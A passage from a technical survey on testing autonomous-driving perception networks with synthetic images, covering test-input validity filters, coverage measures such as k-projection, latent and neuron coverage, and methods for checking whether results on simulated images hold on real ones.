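Dropping the disagreements also raises the validity percentages. For house numbers, SINVAD's validity is 90% when calculated over the 74 images on which the assessors agreed, but 67% over all 100. Maryam and colleagues kept the disagreements in the denominator when they compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, so their validity percentages look lower than Riccio and Tonella's for images of the same quality.

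Some comparisons still leave out the label check. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Hajyahmed and colleagues (2025) scored SINVAD and three other generators on two measures of how often a network misclassified their images and two of how much the images had changed. None of these measures shows whether a misclassified image's original label is still correct.

### Invalid images and coverage scores

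Invalid images can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. Dola and colleagues studied this using neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a threshold. Because a network has no separate part for rejecting invalid inputs, an image of static can activate the same neurons as a street scene.

In an example from Dola and colleagues, a hundred valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons in a small digit classifier, or 69%. Adding a hundred invalid images raised this to 42, or 81%. A tester who aims for high coverage would therefore have a reason to keep the invalid images. Dola and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures. In 72% of cases, the invalid images covered at least as much as the valid ones.

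To avoid this, they built validity into the search. Instead of DeepXplore's usual score for disagreement and coverage, the modified version increases

score(x) + λ · p(x)

where p(x) is the VAE's reconstruction probability for the image x and λ sets how much it counts. The search keeps an image only if the network gets it wrong and p(x) is above DAIV's threshold. From the same starting images, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for digits as the original DeepXplore and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

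But "valid" here means that the VAE accepted the image. Dola and colleagues estimated that 42% of the generated tests were invalid, as were 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's images for three of the four digit classifiers. When Riccio and Tonella later had people assess DLFuzz digits, the assessors agreed on 99 and judged all of them valid. The estimate also depends on the model used to check validity. PixelCNN++, another generative model, rejected every DLFuzz digit.

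So the 42% is probably too high, and some of the images that raised the coverage scores may have been readable. The concern about coverage still applies to images that are actually invalid, because the measure does not exclude them.

### Validators that learn from people

More recent validators learn from human decisions instead of relying on reconstruction error alone. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that looks for defects in photographs of power-grid equipment. The company had 847 photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how well its network would perform in Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths.

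Only 54% of the edited images were valid. Some were whited out, and others had snowflakes in places that made no sense. The company's experts checked the labels as well as validity. They checked whether a cracked insulator was still cracked after the edit and whether an intact one had acquired a crack. The other assessors couldn't do this because they didn't know what a defect looks like.

The validator, HiL-TV, compares each edited image with its original on 13 measures, including VAE reconstruction error. A small classifier uses these measures to predict whether the edit is valid. If it isn't confident enough, a person checks the image, and the classifier learns from the answer. HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people checked 19.5% of the images and 99% when they checked 43%. These figures count the images checked by hand as correct, so when people checked 19.5%, the classifier was right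 on about 95% of the images it decided alone. On a public set of small photographs of cars and other objects, people had to check almost half the images to reach 96% accuracy.

In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier directly on the human validity labels from Riccio and Tonella's study, with additional ImageNet pictures. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its final layers. The table shows how often each validator agreed with people.

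| Validator | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |

DeepSVDD rejects images whose features lie too far from those of the training data. GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and LLaVA are general-purpose models that are given a written definition of validity and used to check whether an image meets it.

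Based on the proportions in the 2022 study, accepting every image would score about 96% on the digits and 81% on the house numbers. DeepNaqqal is the only validator that beats this on either task. Its advantage shrinks when it judges images from a generator it wasn't trained on. In that test, it averaged 81.9% on house numbers, about the same as accepting everything, but on DeepJanus's black-and-white digits it agreed with people 74% of the time, compared with 38% for SelfOracle and 40% for DAIV.

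### Vision-language models as judges

GPT-5.1 and the other general models in this comparison are vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in words. They need no validity labels, but their judgements were erratic. GPT-5.1 accepted only 26% of DLFuzz's digits, although people had accepted all of them. Stronger models have appeared since.

A vision-language model can also confirm labels, which DAIV and SelfOracle cannot do. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses one this way, though it tests vision-language models rather than perception networks. The tool edits a photograph, a question about it, or both, and checks whether the tested model's answer changes. The judging model receives the original with its known answer and the edited version. It first checks whether the known answer still holds, without access to the tested model's output. In a separate call,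 it checks whether that output is wrong.

The tool produced 148,314 apparent failures, and the judge sorted them as follows:

- 81.7% were confirmed failures.
- In 14.8%, the edit had changed the correct answer.
- 2.1% were invalid, or the judge could not decide.
- In 1.4%, the output was correct although it differed from the known answer.

Nine graduate students labelled samples of the confirmed failures and agreed with the judge on 88.8% to 94.6% of them, depending on the task and the type of edit. So a judge can remove most false failures from a set too large for people to check, but roughly one in ten of the failures it confirms may still be false.

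This judge may have done well partly because it could compare each edited input with an original, while the models in the DeepNaqqal study were given one small image alone. The tasks and measures differ too much to be sure. For the braking network, testers could show the judge a recorded frame with its pedestrian box next to the edited frame and ask whether the pedestrian is still there.

Like any network used for labelling, the judge may share the weaknesses of the network under test. If both fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes, the judge will wrongly classify her as removed by the edit, and the testers will discard a true failure. Duan and colleagues chose a judge from a model family they did not test. This probably helps, but it doesn't make the judge's errors independent of those of the tested networks.

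### Unusual but possible scenes

The main objection to DAIV and SelfOracle is that they discard images for being unusual, when a safety test needs such images. A VAE trained on recordings with hardly any wheelchair users may redraw a wheelchair badly, causing the filter to reject the image. Since the braking network has the same gap in its training, the filter removes the images most likely to reveal a real failure, and the network's test results improve.

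A validator with a low false-alarm rate can still reject every valid image of a rare subject. Riccio and Tonella set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate to 0.01%, or one in 10,000 ordinary images. If wheelchair users appear in one in 10,000 of those images, SelfOracle could reject every image that shows them without exceeding that rate.

None of these studies measured how many valid street scenes such a filter rejects. The 46 readable house numbers from DeepJanus show that it can reject many valid images that differ from the training data in only one respect, such as colour. Rejecting those 46 lost few usable tests, because only about four of them still showed a 5. A rendered image of a wheelchair user, however, comes with a correct label, so rejecting it would lose a usable test.

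One answer is to judge images by their content instead of their resemblance to the training data, as DeepNaqqal and the vision-language judges are meant to do. This removes the explicit preference for ordinary images. But a validator trained on human labels can also misjudge things absent from its examples, and DeepNaqqal's examples were limited to misclassified 5s and pizzas.

Another option is to have people review the images the filter rejects. In the 2022 study, DAIV rejected 256 of the 914 images on which the assessors agreed, and 216 of those were valid. Reviewing all the rejections would have recovered every valid image, but the filter would then have saved no work, because people have to confirm the labels of the accepted images anyway. Reviewing a random sample takes less effort. If 40 of 50 sampled rejections are valid, the filter is unsuitable for that test set. HiL-TV's rule of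 sending uncertain cases to a person is less reliable for this purpose, since a classifier can be confident but wrong about a scene unlike any in its training data.

Dola and colleagues suggest keeping the filter when the system is in use. The network then answers only when the filter accepts the image, and otherwise the system reports an error. Testers can therefore test the network only on accepted images and test the filter separately on a much wider range of images.

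Whether that is safe depends on what the car does after a rejection. A robotaxi might slow down, but SMIRK brakes only if its second network accepts the camera image. If that network rejects an image of a wheelchair user as too unusual, the car does not brake. Testers have to count that as a missed pedestrian, even if the detection network found her.

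## Measuring how much of the input space a test set covers

After removing invalid images and correcting the labels, testers can measure how much of the input space the remaining set covers. Coverage is a fraction, and it means little unless testers state what they are counting in the denominator. Nobody can count all the images a car might encounter, so every measure is based on something else. Some are based on combinations of listed conditions, such as a wet road at night, and others on regions of a generator's latent space or neurons inside the network under test. The same test set can therefore score 20% on one measure and 73% on another.

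### Counting pairs of conditions

In *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) describe six photographs of the same stretch of motorway near Munich by five conditions:

- weather (cloudy, rainy or sunny)
- curvature (straight, left bend or right bend)
- time (day or night)
- the car's lane (inner or outer)
- road surface (dry or wet)

These allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 full combinations. The six photographs cover six of them, or 8.3%. Each further two-valued condition doubles the total. The researchers say real projects can easily have 40 conditions. If each had two values, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

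Their alternative, k-projection coverage, looks at only k conditions at a time. With k = 2, the test set has to contain every pair of values from two different conditions, such as night with a wet road. If condition i has |Cᵢ| values, the number of pairs is

Σ |Cᵢ| · |Cⱼ|, summed over all i < j

In the example, weather and curvature give 9 pairs. There are six ways to combine either of them with a two-valued condition, and each gives 6 pairs. There are three ways to combine the two-valued conditions with each other, and each gives 4 pairs. The total is 9 + 36 + 12 = 57. Each photograph covers ten pairs, and the six photographs together cover 32 of the 57, or 56%.

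With 40 two-valued conditions there are 3,120 pairs of values, and nine well-chosen images can cover them all. Full pair coverage is therefore achievable, but it is a weak requirement. A test set can meet it without including an image of a pedestrian in dark clothes on a wet road at night, and such a set will miss a failure that occurs only when all three conditions are present. Testers can set k = 3 to require such triples, which takes more images.

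Testers can also use the missing pairs to decide what to record or render next. A solver chooses one value for each condition so that the new image covers as many missing pairs as possible. For the six photographs, it chooses a cloudy night, the inner lane, a right bend and a dry road. That image would cover seven more pairs and raise coverage to 39 of 57, or 68%. Testers can exclude impossible pairs, such as sunshine at night, so that the solver doesn't choose them.

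In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) connected such a solver to a driving simulator. They started with five images and six conditions, including the number of lanes and whether another car was ahead. The solver specified six more images, and the resulting 11 covered every possible pair but at most 15% of the possible full combinations.

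All these percentages leave out attributes that nobody listed, because an unlisted attribute never enters the denominator.

### Classifying recorded drives

Calculating condition coverage for a recording requires knowing which conditions it shows. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) uses software to identify them. It arranges the conditions in a tree, so that a lane change, for example, appears only under roads with several lanes. A logical formula determines whether a stretch of driving belongs on a branch. A car counts as being in a junction if its road is part of one in at least 80% of the recorded moments. A pedestrian counts as crossing if at any moment someone is in the car's lane and at most 10 m ahead.

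They simulated 100 five-minute drives with up to 200 vehicles and analysed each drive from every vehicle's point of view. Cutting the drives into junctions and road sections gave 113,767 segments, or 1,104 hours of driving. They then measured coverage for the whole tree and for parts of it.

| Part of the tree | Classes covered |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
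| Pedestrians crossing in different surroundings | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes and signs with other road users | 48% |
| Full tree | 26% |

The simplest part of the tree was complete after 12,233 segments, but 3,702 classes in the full tree were still empty at the end. More driving of the same kind would fill them slowly, because most of it repeats common situations. For example, when the researchers combined roads with other road users, 15 of the 175 classes they found contained 85,120 segments, or three quarters of the total.

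No segment combined a yield sign with heavy traffic, because the only yield sign on the three maps stood at a junction on a small side road. Driving on another map would probably help more than another thousand hours on these three. Other classes may be empty because they are impossible. The tree doesn't rule out every unrealistic combination, so its total is an upper bound on the number of possible classes, and 26% may understate the share of them that the drives covered.

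The simulator gave the software the exact position of every car and pedestrian. For real recordings, the software would have to get these positions from sensors or human labels. If it used the pedestrian detector under test and the detector missed a pedestrian, the software would count the segment in a class without pedestrians.

### Dividing up a latent space

If nobody has listed the conditions, testers can encode their images with a variational autoencoder (VAE) and count which parts of its latent space they reach. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed a measure of this kind called manifold combination coverage. They divide each of the d latent dimensions into k sections of equal probability, which gives kᵈ cells. The coverage of a test set T is

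|{cell(x) : x ∈ T}| / kᵈ

where cell(x) is the cell that contains the latent vector of image x.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, gives a small example. The researchers divided each of a VAE's two latent dimensions into ten sections, making 100 cells. They tested 45 handwritten digits, deliberately leaving out every 2 and 6, and these covered 34 of the cells. When they decoded vectors from the empty cells, some of the images showed 2s and 6s, so a tester could use the VAE to see what was missing.

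Byun and Rayadurgam's experiment divided each of eight dimensions into three sections, giving 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. A large collection of handwritten digits covered 83.6% of them. Subsets containing only one of the ten digits covered between 14% and 30%, so the measure detected the loss of variety.

The VAE's training images covered only 88.8% of the cells, leaving about 735 empty. If all cells were equally likely, 60,000 images would leave about one empty on average. The latent dimensions are evidently not independent, and some combinations of sections may not correspond to any digit that people write. To reach 100% coverage, a tester may therefore have to fill some cells with unreadable images.

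*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) deals with part of this problem by filtering out images unlike the training data, so that invalid images cannot raise the score. It also ignores latent dimensions that encode nothing. In a VAE trained on simple shapes, five dimensions controlled position, size, rotation and shape, but changing the sixth had no visible effect, so counting its sections would only have added noise.

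The same idea can produce test images. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents CIT4DNN, a tool that divides each latent dimension into 20 intervals and samples vectors until every pair of intervals from different dimensions has occurred. For digits, the VAE has nine useful dimensions, which give 512 billion cells but at most 14,400 pairs. Between 528 and 832 images were enough to cover all pairs, depending on the dataset.

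CIT4DNN can also sample only rare vectors, which lie at unusual distances from the centre of the latent space. The researchers compared the ordinary 99% of the distribution with a region that holds about 0.01% of it, this time covering all triples of intervals. For digits, the share of images that revealed a fault rose from 5% in the ordinary region (768 of 14,658) to 20% in the rare one (3,145 of 16,073). For clothing images, it rose only from 24% to 27%.

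A "fault" here means that two networks trained for the same task gave different answers. Two good networks can disagree about a digit that people can't read, so some of the increase in faults on digits may come from invalid or ambiguous images. The researchers' study of realism doesn't rule this out, because it used only images from the ordinary region.

Full latent coverage covers only what the generator learned. CIT4DNN reaches 100% latent coverage by construction, whatever images the VAE was trained on. If those images were all taken by day, a test set can cover every pair of intervals without including an image of a street at night.

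Adding real images of a missing group may not change the score either. Suppose the VAE's training images included no wheelchairs. Its encoder will still map a photograph of a wheelchair user to some vector, perhaps one close to those for cyclists. If that vector falls in a cell that already contains images of cyclists, the new photograph does not raise coverage, although it may be the most useful image in the set.

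### Counting active neurons

Programmers often measure how many lines of a program their tests run, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that it never reaches. For a neural network this says almost nothing, since every image runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, which counts active neurons instead of executed lines:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

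N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for image x, and t is the activation threshold. Testers hope that a test set that activates more neurons will reveal more faults.

The result depends heavily on t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same input covers 67% at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75. The result also depends on the network. In the DeepXplore experiments, the same 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100% of the neurons.

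The measure may hardly change when a test set leaves out most kinds of input. Byun and Rayadurgam's whole collection of digits covered 73.5% of the neurons in their network, and each subset with a single digit covered 73.3% or 73.4%. One likely reason is that a single neuron seldom determines the answer. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues raise this objection in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) and suggest instead counting on-off patterns for pairs or triples of neurons in the same layer.

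Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage is associated with more faults. They took two standard attacks, which change an image's pixels slightly to cause an error, and added a term that rewards activity spread across more neurons. Running the modified attacks with different settings produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage was associated with less natural images.

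This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating images, but weaker evidence about using it to choose among recorded images, because all the failures came from pixel attacks.

Researchers have also proposed finer measures. k-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts how many the test set reaches. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range. Surprise adequacy compares a layer's activity on a test image with its activity on the training images, and the test set should range from familiar to very unfamiliar images. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates several of the neuron-based measures for the same test set.

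Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl compared many of these measures on nine networks, three each for digits, small photographs and steering a car. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept an image only if it raised the coverage score. The pool contained newly collected images and, for digits and photographs, noisy or distorted ones. It did not include images designed to fool a network.

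On digits and photographs, none of the purely neuron-based measures was meaningfully better than random choice at finding failures. Surprise adequacy did better on digits, where 15% to 27% of the chosen images revealed failures, compared with 11% or 12% for random choice. Manifold combination coverage did worse than random choice on digits, at 7% or 8%, but better on the steering task, at 31% to 65% compared with 16% or 17% for random choice. The steering images came from different circumstances than the training data, which probably helped manifold combination coverage because it favours variety.

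A simpler method, choosing the images about which the network was least certain, usually beat all of them. Of the images chosen this way, 31% to 41% revealed failures on digits and 56% to 78% on steering. Adding a coverage measure lowered the share that revealed failures. However, a tester who looks only at uncertain answers will miss confident mistakes, such as wrongly classifying a road as empty, which can lead a car not to brake.

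### Comparing scores for real and synthetic sets

| Source of the test set | Conditions | Latent regions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Common combinations fill quickly, rare ones slowly | High if the recordings resemble the VAE's training images | Can be high even for a narrow set |
| Formal input model | Up to 100% of the listed conditions | Low if the scenes look alike to the encoder or a filter rejects them | Rendering errors may raise it |
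| Trained generator | Unknown until someone labels the images | Up to 100% of its own latent space | Invalid images can raise it |

Images from a formal input model or a trained generator can score 100% on a coverage measure that has the same gaps as their source. Testers learn more by applying each source's measure to the other. They can encode rendered images with a VAE trained on recordings and see which regions of the latent space stay empty, or label a sample of generated images with the conditions from the operational design domain (ODD).

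Coverage scores from different kinds of measure are not comparable, because each is a percentage of something different. In Byun and Rayadurgam's experiment, a test set made up only of handwritten zeros covers 10% of the digits, 19.6% of the latent cells and 73.4% of the neurons.

Even two scores of the same kind may not be comparable. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl describe two equally good networks, one whose neurons always output values above zero and one whose neurons can output negative values. If a neuron counts as covered when its output is above zero, a single image covers nearly all of the first network and much less of the second. Latent coverage also changes with the VAE and the number of sections, and condition coverage changes when someone adds a condition to the list. A percentage is therefore useful mainly for comparing test sets under one fixed definition, and even then the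 list of empty cells is usually more informative.

### Covering a condition and measuring its failure rate

Most coverage measures count a cell as covered once it contains one image. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) warns that testing each combination once may be inadequate for machine learning. A conventional program that correctly handles one input from a well-chosen group will often handle the rest too, but a network may detect one pedestrian on a wet night and miss another.

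Suppose the braking network misses 10% of pedestrians on wet nights. A single image of a pedestrian on a wet night is enough to cover the condition, but the network has a 90% chance of passing that test. With 30 independent pedestrians, the chance that it detects them all is 4%. To show that the miss rate on wet nights is at most 1%, the testers need about 300 independent pedestrians without a miss, by the 3/n rule.

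The number of images needed grows quickly when every cell must contain 300. The motorway example would need 21,600 images for its 72 full combinations. Covering only pairs of conditions would take at least 2,700, because weather and curvature alone have nine pairs and each image can count towards only one of them. The testers then get a failure rate for each pair, averaged over whatever other conditions the images happened to show.

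Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka's version of k-projection coverage lets testers require more images of some combinations of conditions than of others. Testers give each value a weight, and can reserve high weights for the conditions that worry them most. The product of the weights in a combination is the number of images it needs. If night has a weight of 20 and a wet road has a weight of 15, the set needs 300 images of wet roads at night before that pair counts as fully covered.

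These counts don't measure how often each condition occurs on the road. In a set with equal numbers of images for all four combinations of light and road surface, wet nights make up a quarter of the images. To get an overall miss rate, testers therefore have to weight the miss rate for each combination by that combination's share of real driving.

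## Checking that results on synthetic images hold on real ones

A test set can contain enough correctly labelled images of every condition and still give the wrong answer, because the network may handle synthetic images differently from real ones. Testers can check this wherever they have a real and a synthetic image of the same scene:

1. Collect real images that the network was not trained on, and write a scene description for each.
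2. Make a synthetic partner for each image from the same description.
3. Run the same fixed network on both images.
4. For each pedestrian, record whether the network found them in both images, in one or in neither.

Suppose the testers do this for 1,000 pedestrians and get these (invented) results:

| | Missed in the real image | Found in the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the synthetic image | 10 shared failures | 30 false alarms |
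| Found in the synthetic image | 30 cases of false confidence | 930 shared successes |

The miss rate is 4% on both kinds of image, but only a quarter of the failures on each kind also occur on the other. Comparing only the totals would not show this. The synthetic images would be good for estimating the overall miss rate here but poor for finding out which pedestrians the network misses.

If testers restage only the scenes that failed in simulation, they fill in only the top row of the table and learn nothing about false confidence. They also have to restage scenes that passed, even though most of them will pass again. If they restage 300 independent scenes that passed in simulation and none fails in reality, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on false confidence.

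Even two real photographs of the same street would produce some disagreement. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) suggests using matched pairs of real images to measure normal variation. A synthetic image passes if its difference from its real partner falls within the range that covers, say, 95% of the real pairs.

### Matching the conditions, with rain as an example

The easiest way to get pairs of real and synthetic images is to recreate real drives in a simulator. Virtual KITTI 2 does this for five drives from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Its virtual camera follows the path of the real one frame by frame.

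Weather is harder to match, even with real water. Some test facilities spray artificial rain on real sensors and describe the test by the intensity they set, but the rain they produce can be lighter than that. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two such facilities. A setting of 50 mm per hour produced an average of 31 mm per hour at one, and a setting of 175 mm per hour produced 139 mm per hour at the other.

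Xia and colleagues also measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that it fell unevenly. The rain along two paths through this area corresponded to 11.5 and 8.3 mm of natural rain per hour. The size and speed of the drops also affect how rain scatters light.

In another experiment they describe, a lidar sensor received fewer points from a target as the rain got heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and where they fell. A tester who knew only the nominal intensity might have concluded that the sensor works better in extreme rain. Rendered rain carries the same risk, since writing "rain = 50 mm/h" in a scene description doesn't ensure that the result resembles real rain of that intensity, and someone has to compare the two.

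### Four definitions of fidelity

Testers also need to decide how close a synthetic image has to be to its real partner, and in what respect. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) gives four definitions. Let x be a synthetic image made from the scene description s, and let R(s) be the set of all real images that fit s. Let f be the network and fˡ(x) the values it computes at layer l for x. Under each definition, x is faithful if R(s) contains at least one real image x′ that meets the condition in the table.

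| Type of fidelity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Pixel | d(x, x′) ≤ ε |
| Latent feature | d(fˡ(x), fˡ(x′)) ≤ ε for every chosen layer l |
| Output | d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε |
| Safety | A(f(x)) = A(f(x′)) |

Here d is a distance measure and ε is a tolerance, and both can differ from row to row. A keeps only the parts of the output that matter for safety. Pixel fidelity is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on the network under test.

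Testers don't have every image in R(s), so they compare x with the real images they have collected. The closest of these may be further from x than the closest image in R(s). The measured distance is therefore an upper bound on the distance from x to R(s), which makes the check cautious in this respect.

The words "at least one" make the definition of safety fidelity lenient in another way. Suppose the network finds the pedestrian in a synthetic image and in one of 1,000 real images with the same description, but misses it in the other 999. The synthetic image meets the definition, yet relying on it would be a mistake. Testers who worry about false confidence therefore need several real images per description, or a description so detailed that few different images fit it.

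### When similar pixels guarantee similar outputs

Similar pixels don't guarantee similar outputs, because a tiny change to an image can alter what a network reports. Cheng and colleagues prove a lemma that gives the missing condition. Suppose the network is robust around x up to a distance r, meaning that

d(x, z) ≤ r implies d(f(x), f(z)) ≤ ε_out, for every image z.

If some real image x′ in R(s) lies within ε_in of x, and ε_in ≤ r, then x has output fidelity with tolerance ε_out, because x′ is one of the images z that the robustness condition covers.

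The condition is hard to meet. Suppose the distance between two images is the largest difference at any pixel, and the network is robust to changes of 2 brightness levels out of 256. If the renderer puts the edge of a coat one pixel too far to the left, some pixels will differ by 50 levels or more. The lemma then gives no guarantee, however realistic the image looks. The network may still give the same output for both images, but testers have to run it on both to find out.

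### A near car and a far car

Requiring identical outputs would be too strict, since some differences don't affect safety. Cheng and colleagues give the example of an emergency-braking system in the rain, with one car close ahead and another far away. In the table, 1 means that the car or the rain is present, or that the network reports it.

| | Near car | Far car | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description | 1 | 1 | 1 |
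| Read from the real image | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Read from the synthetic image | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network reports only cars, so the rain value in every row comes from the scene description. Only the near car matters for braking. The network finds it in the synthetic image but misses it in the real one, so the safety results differ and the synthetic result gives false confidence.

Now suppose that the network finds both cars in the real image and misses only the far one in the synthetic image. The outputs still differ, but the synthetic image passes the safety comparison because the vehicle does not need to brake for the far car. A renderer can therefore draw distant objects badly without invalidating the test.

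Somebody has to decide which objects matter, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined "safety concern" precisely. In their experiment, they ignored every object that looked smaller than a set size, assuming it was far away, which they call an oversimplification. This would be dangerous for pedestrians, because a child looks smaller than an adult at the same distance, so a size limit would exclude children at some distances where it still included adults.

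### Tuning a generator on 90 real images

If a generator's images cause different failures than real images do, testers can try to adjust the generator. Cheng and colleagues tried this with three object detectors, 90 photographs from KITTI and three sets of synthetic versions of those photographs. For one set, they restyled the photographs to look like images from CARLA, a driving simulator. For the other two, they used a diffusion model to redraw each photograph, working from its outlines in one set and from a map of distances in the other.

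They then varied the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images from 0.8 to 1.2 times the original in steps of 0.1, which gives 125 settings. For each setting, they counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in only one image of a pair, so the count includes both false alarms and false confidence. The table gives the counts for the best and worst settings.

| Detector | CARLA style | Redrawn from outlines | Redrawn from distances |
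|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 to 123 | 216 to 231 | 230 to 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 to 244 | 475 to 512 | 592 to 610 |
| SSD300 | 105 to 130 | 107 to 117 | 240 to 256 |

The best setting produced 3% to 19% fewer disagreements than the worst. The choice of generator made a much bigger difference. With every detector, the images redrawn from distances led to more than twice as many disagreements as the CARLA-style images. The best setting also varied between detectors, so testers may have to repeat the tuning when the network changes.

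It is less clear how much tuning helps, because Cheng and colleagues don't give the counts for unadjusted images, and the worst of 125 settings is an easy standard to beat. They also chose and scored the settings on the same 90 images, though they plan to use separate images in later work. They note that tuning is useful only if it carries over to scenes that have no matching real image. A setting could also lower the total by removing many false alarms while adding a few cases of false confidence, which would be a bad trade for a safety test. Reporting the two counts separately would show whether this happened.

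For a fourth set of images, the researchers had ChatGPT describe each photograph and DALL-E 3 draw a new image from the description. They couldn't control how many cars appeared or where, so instead of comparing the images car by car, they compared the share of nearby objects that the detector missed in each set.

### Translating simulator images into realistic ones

Testers can have a trained generator redraw the simulator's image in the style of real photographs, instead of adjusting the contrast. The simulator still supplies the scene description and the label, while the generator adds what the renderer lacks, such as the texture of worn asphalt.

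Safaei and colleagues tried this with 2,126 pairs of real and simulated images from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. They redrew the simulated images with a diffusion model, and a small additional network chose its settings for each image. They tested a network that steers, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. On pairs held back from the tuning, redrawing increased the agreement between outputs on real and synthetic images by 0.18 for steering, 0.21 for the drivable area and 0.32 for lane lines, on scales from 0 to 1.

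Safaei and colleagues warn that image translation without explicit constraints can change the content of a scene, for example by removing a pedestrian or shifting a lane boundary. This can happen because many translators are trained only to produce images that resemble a collection of real ones. If pedestrians are common in the simulated streets and rare in the real collection, erasing some of them makes the translated images more like the real ones.

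If the translator erases a pedestrian, the simulator's label becomes wrong. Smaller changes can make the test misleading even when the label stays correct. For example, giving a pedestrian in dark clothes a brighter coat makes the test easier and may hide a real failure.

Some diffusion models accept an outline or a map of object classes as a constraint, which helps keep objects in place. Testers can also run a segmentation network on the image before and after translation and look for objects that have moved or disappeared. A general realism score is a poor substitute for these checks. Safaei and colleagues cite evidence that popular realism scores hardly correlate with how well networks perform on the images.

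### Whether the network relies on the same evidence

A network can also give the same output on a real image and its synthetic counterpart for different reasons. Suppose a renderer draws an unnaturally sharp shadow under every pedestrian. The braking network might recognise real pedestrians by their outline and rendered ones by the shadow. It would then detect both pedestrians in a pair as long as the outline was clear. But at night, when the outline is faint, it would detect the rendered pedestrian and miss the real one.

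*Quantifying Fidelity*, which first appeared in December 2025, introduces a measure called decisive-feature fidelity to detect such differences. For each image, a search looks for the smallest change that would alter the network's output. The pixels it has to change form a map of the evidence the network used. The researchers average this map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compare the maps of the real image x′ and the synthetic image x:

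D = (1/256) Σ (Mᵢ(x) − Mᵢ(x′))²

Mᵢ is the value of the map in cell i, and a small D means the network relied on similar parts of both images.

Output agreement is a poor indicator of whether the evidence matches. If similar outputs usually came from similar evidence, D and output agreement would have a strong negative correlation, but on the held-out pairs the correlations were −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for the drivable area and 0.13 for lane lines. In a single image pair, tuning the generator only for output agreement cut the difference between the drivable-area outputs by 74% but increased D by 16%.

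Developers can't tell from a large D what to fix in their simulator, so Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, sort the evidence by type of object. A segmentation network assigns each grid cell to one of 19 classes, such as road, building or sky, and the method computes the average evidence per cell for each class. For the steering network, terrain, walls and sky counted for more in the synthetic images than in the real ones, and traffic signs, trucks and buildings for less. Developers might start with how the simulator draws the roadside and the sky.

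The steering results need caution, though. The search was supposed to get within 0.08 of a target output, but in half of the runs the researchers checked, it ended at least 0.40 away. Many of the steering maps may therefore show changes that would not have altered the output as intended.

### Testing the evidence measure itself

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested these measures more thoroughly than the two earlier papers. They made two modified copies of the steering network. One learned to steer by a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness encoded the steering angle. The other was trained with the same kind of patch, but the patch's brightness was unrelated to the steering angle, so this copy still had to rely on the road.

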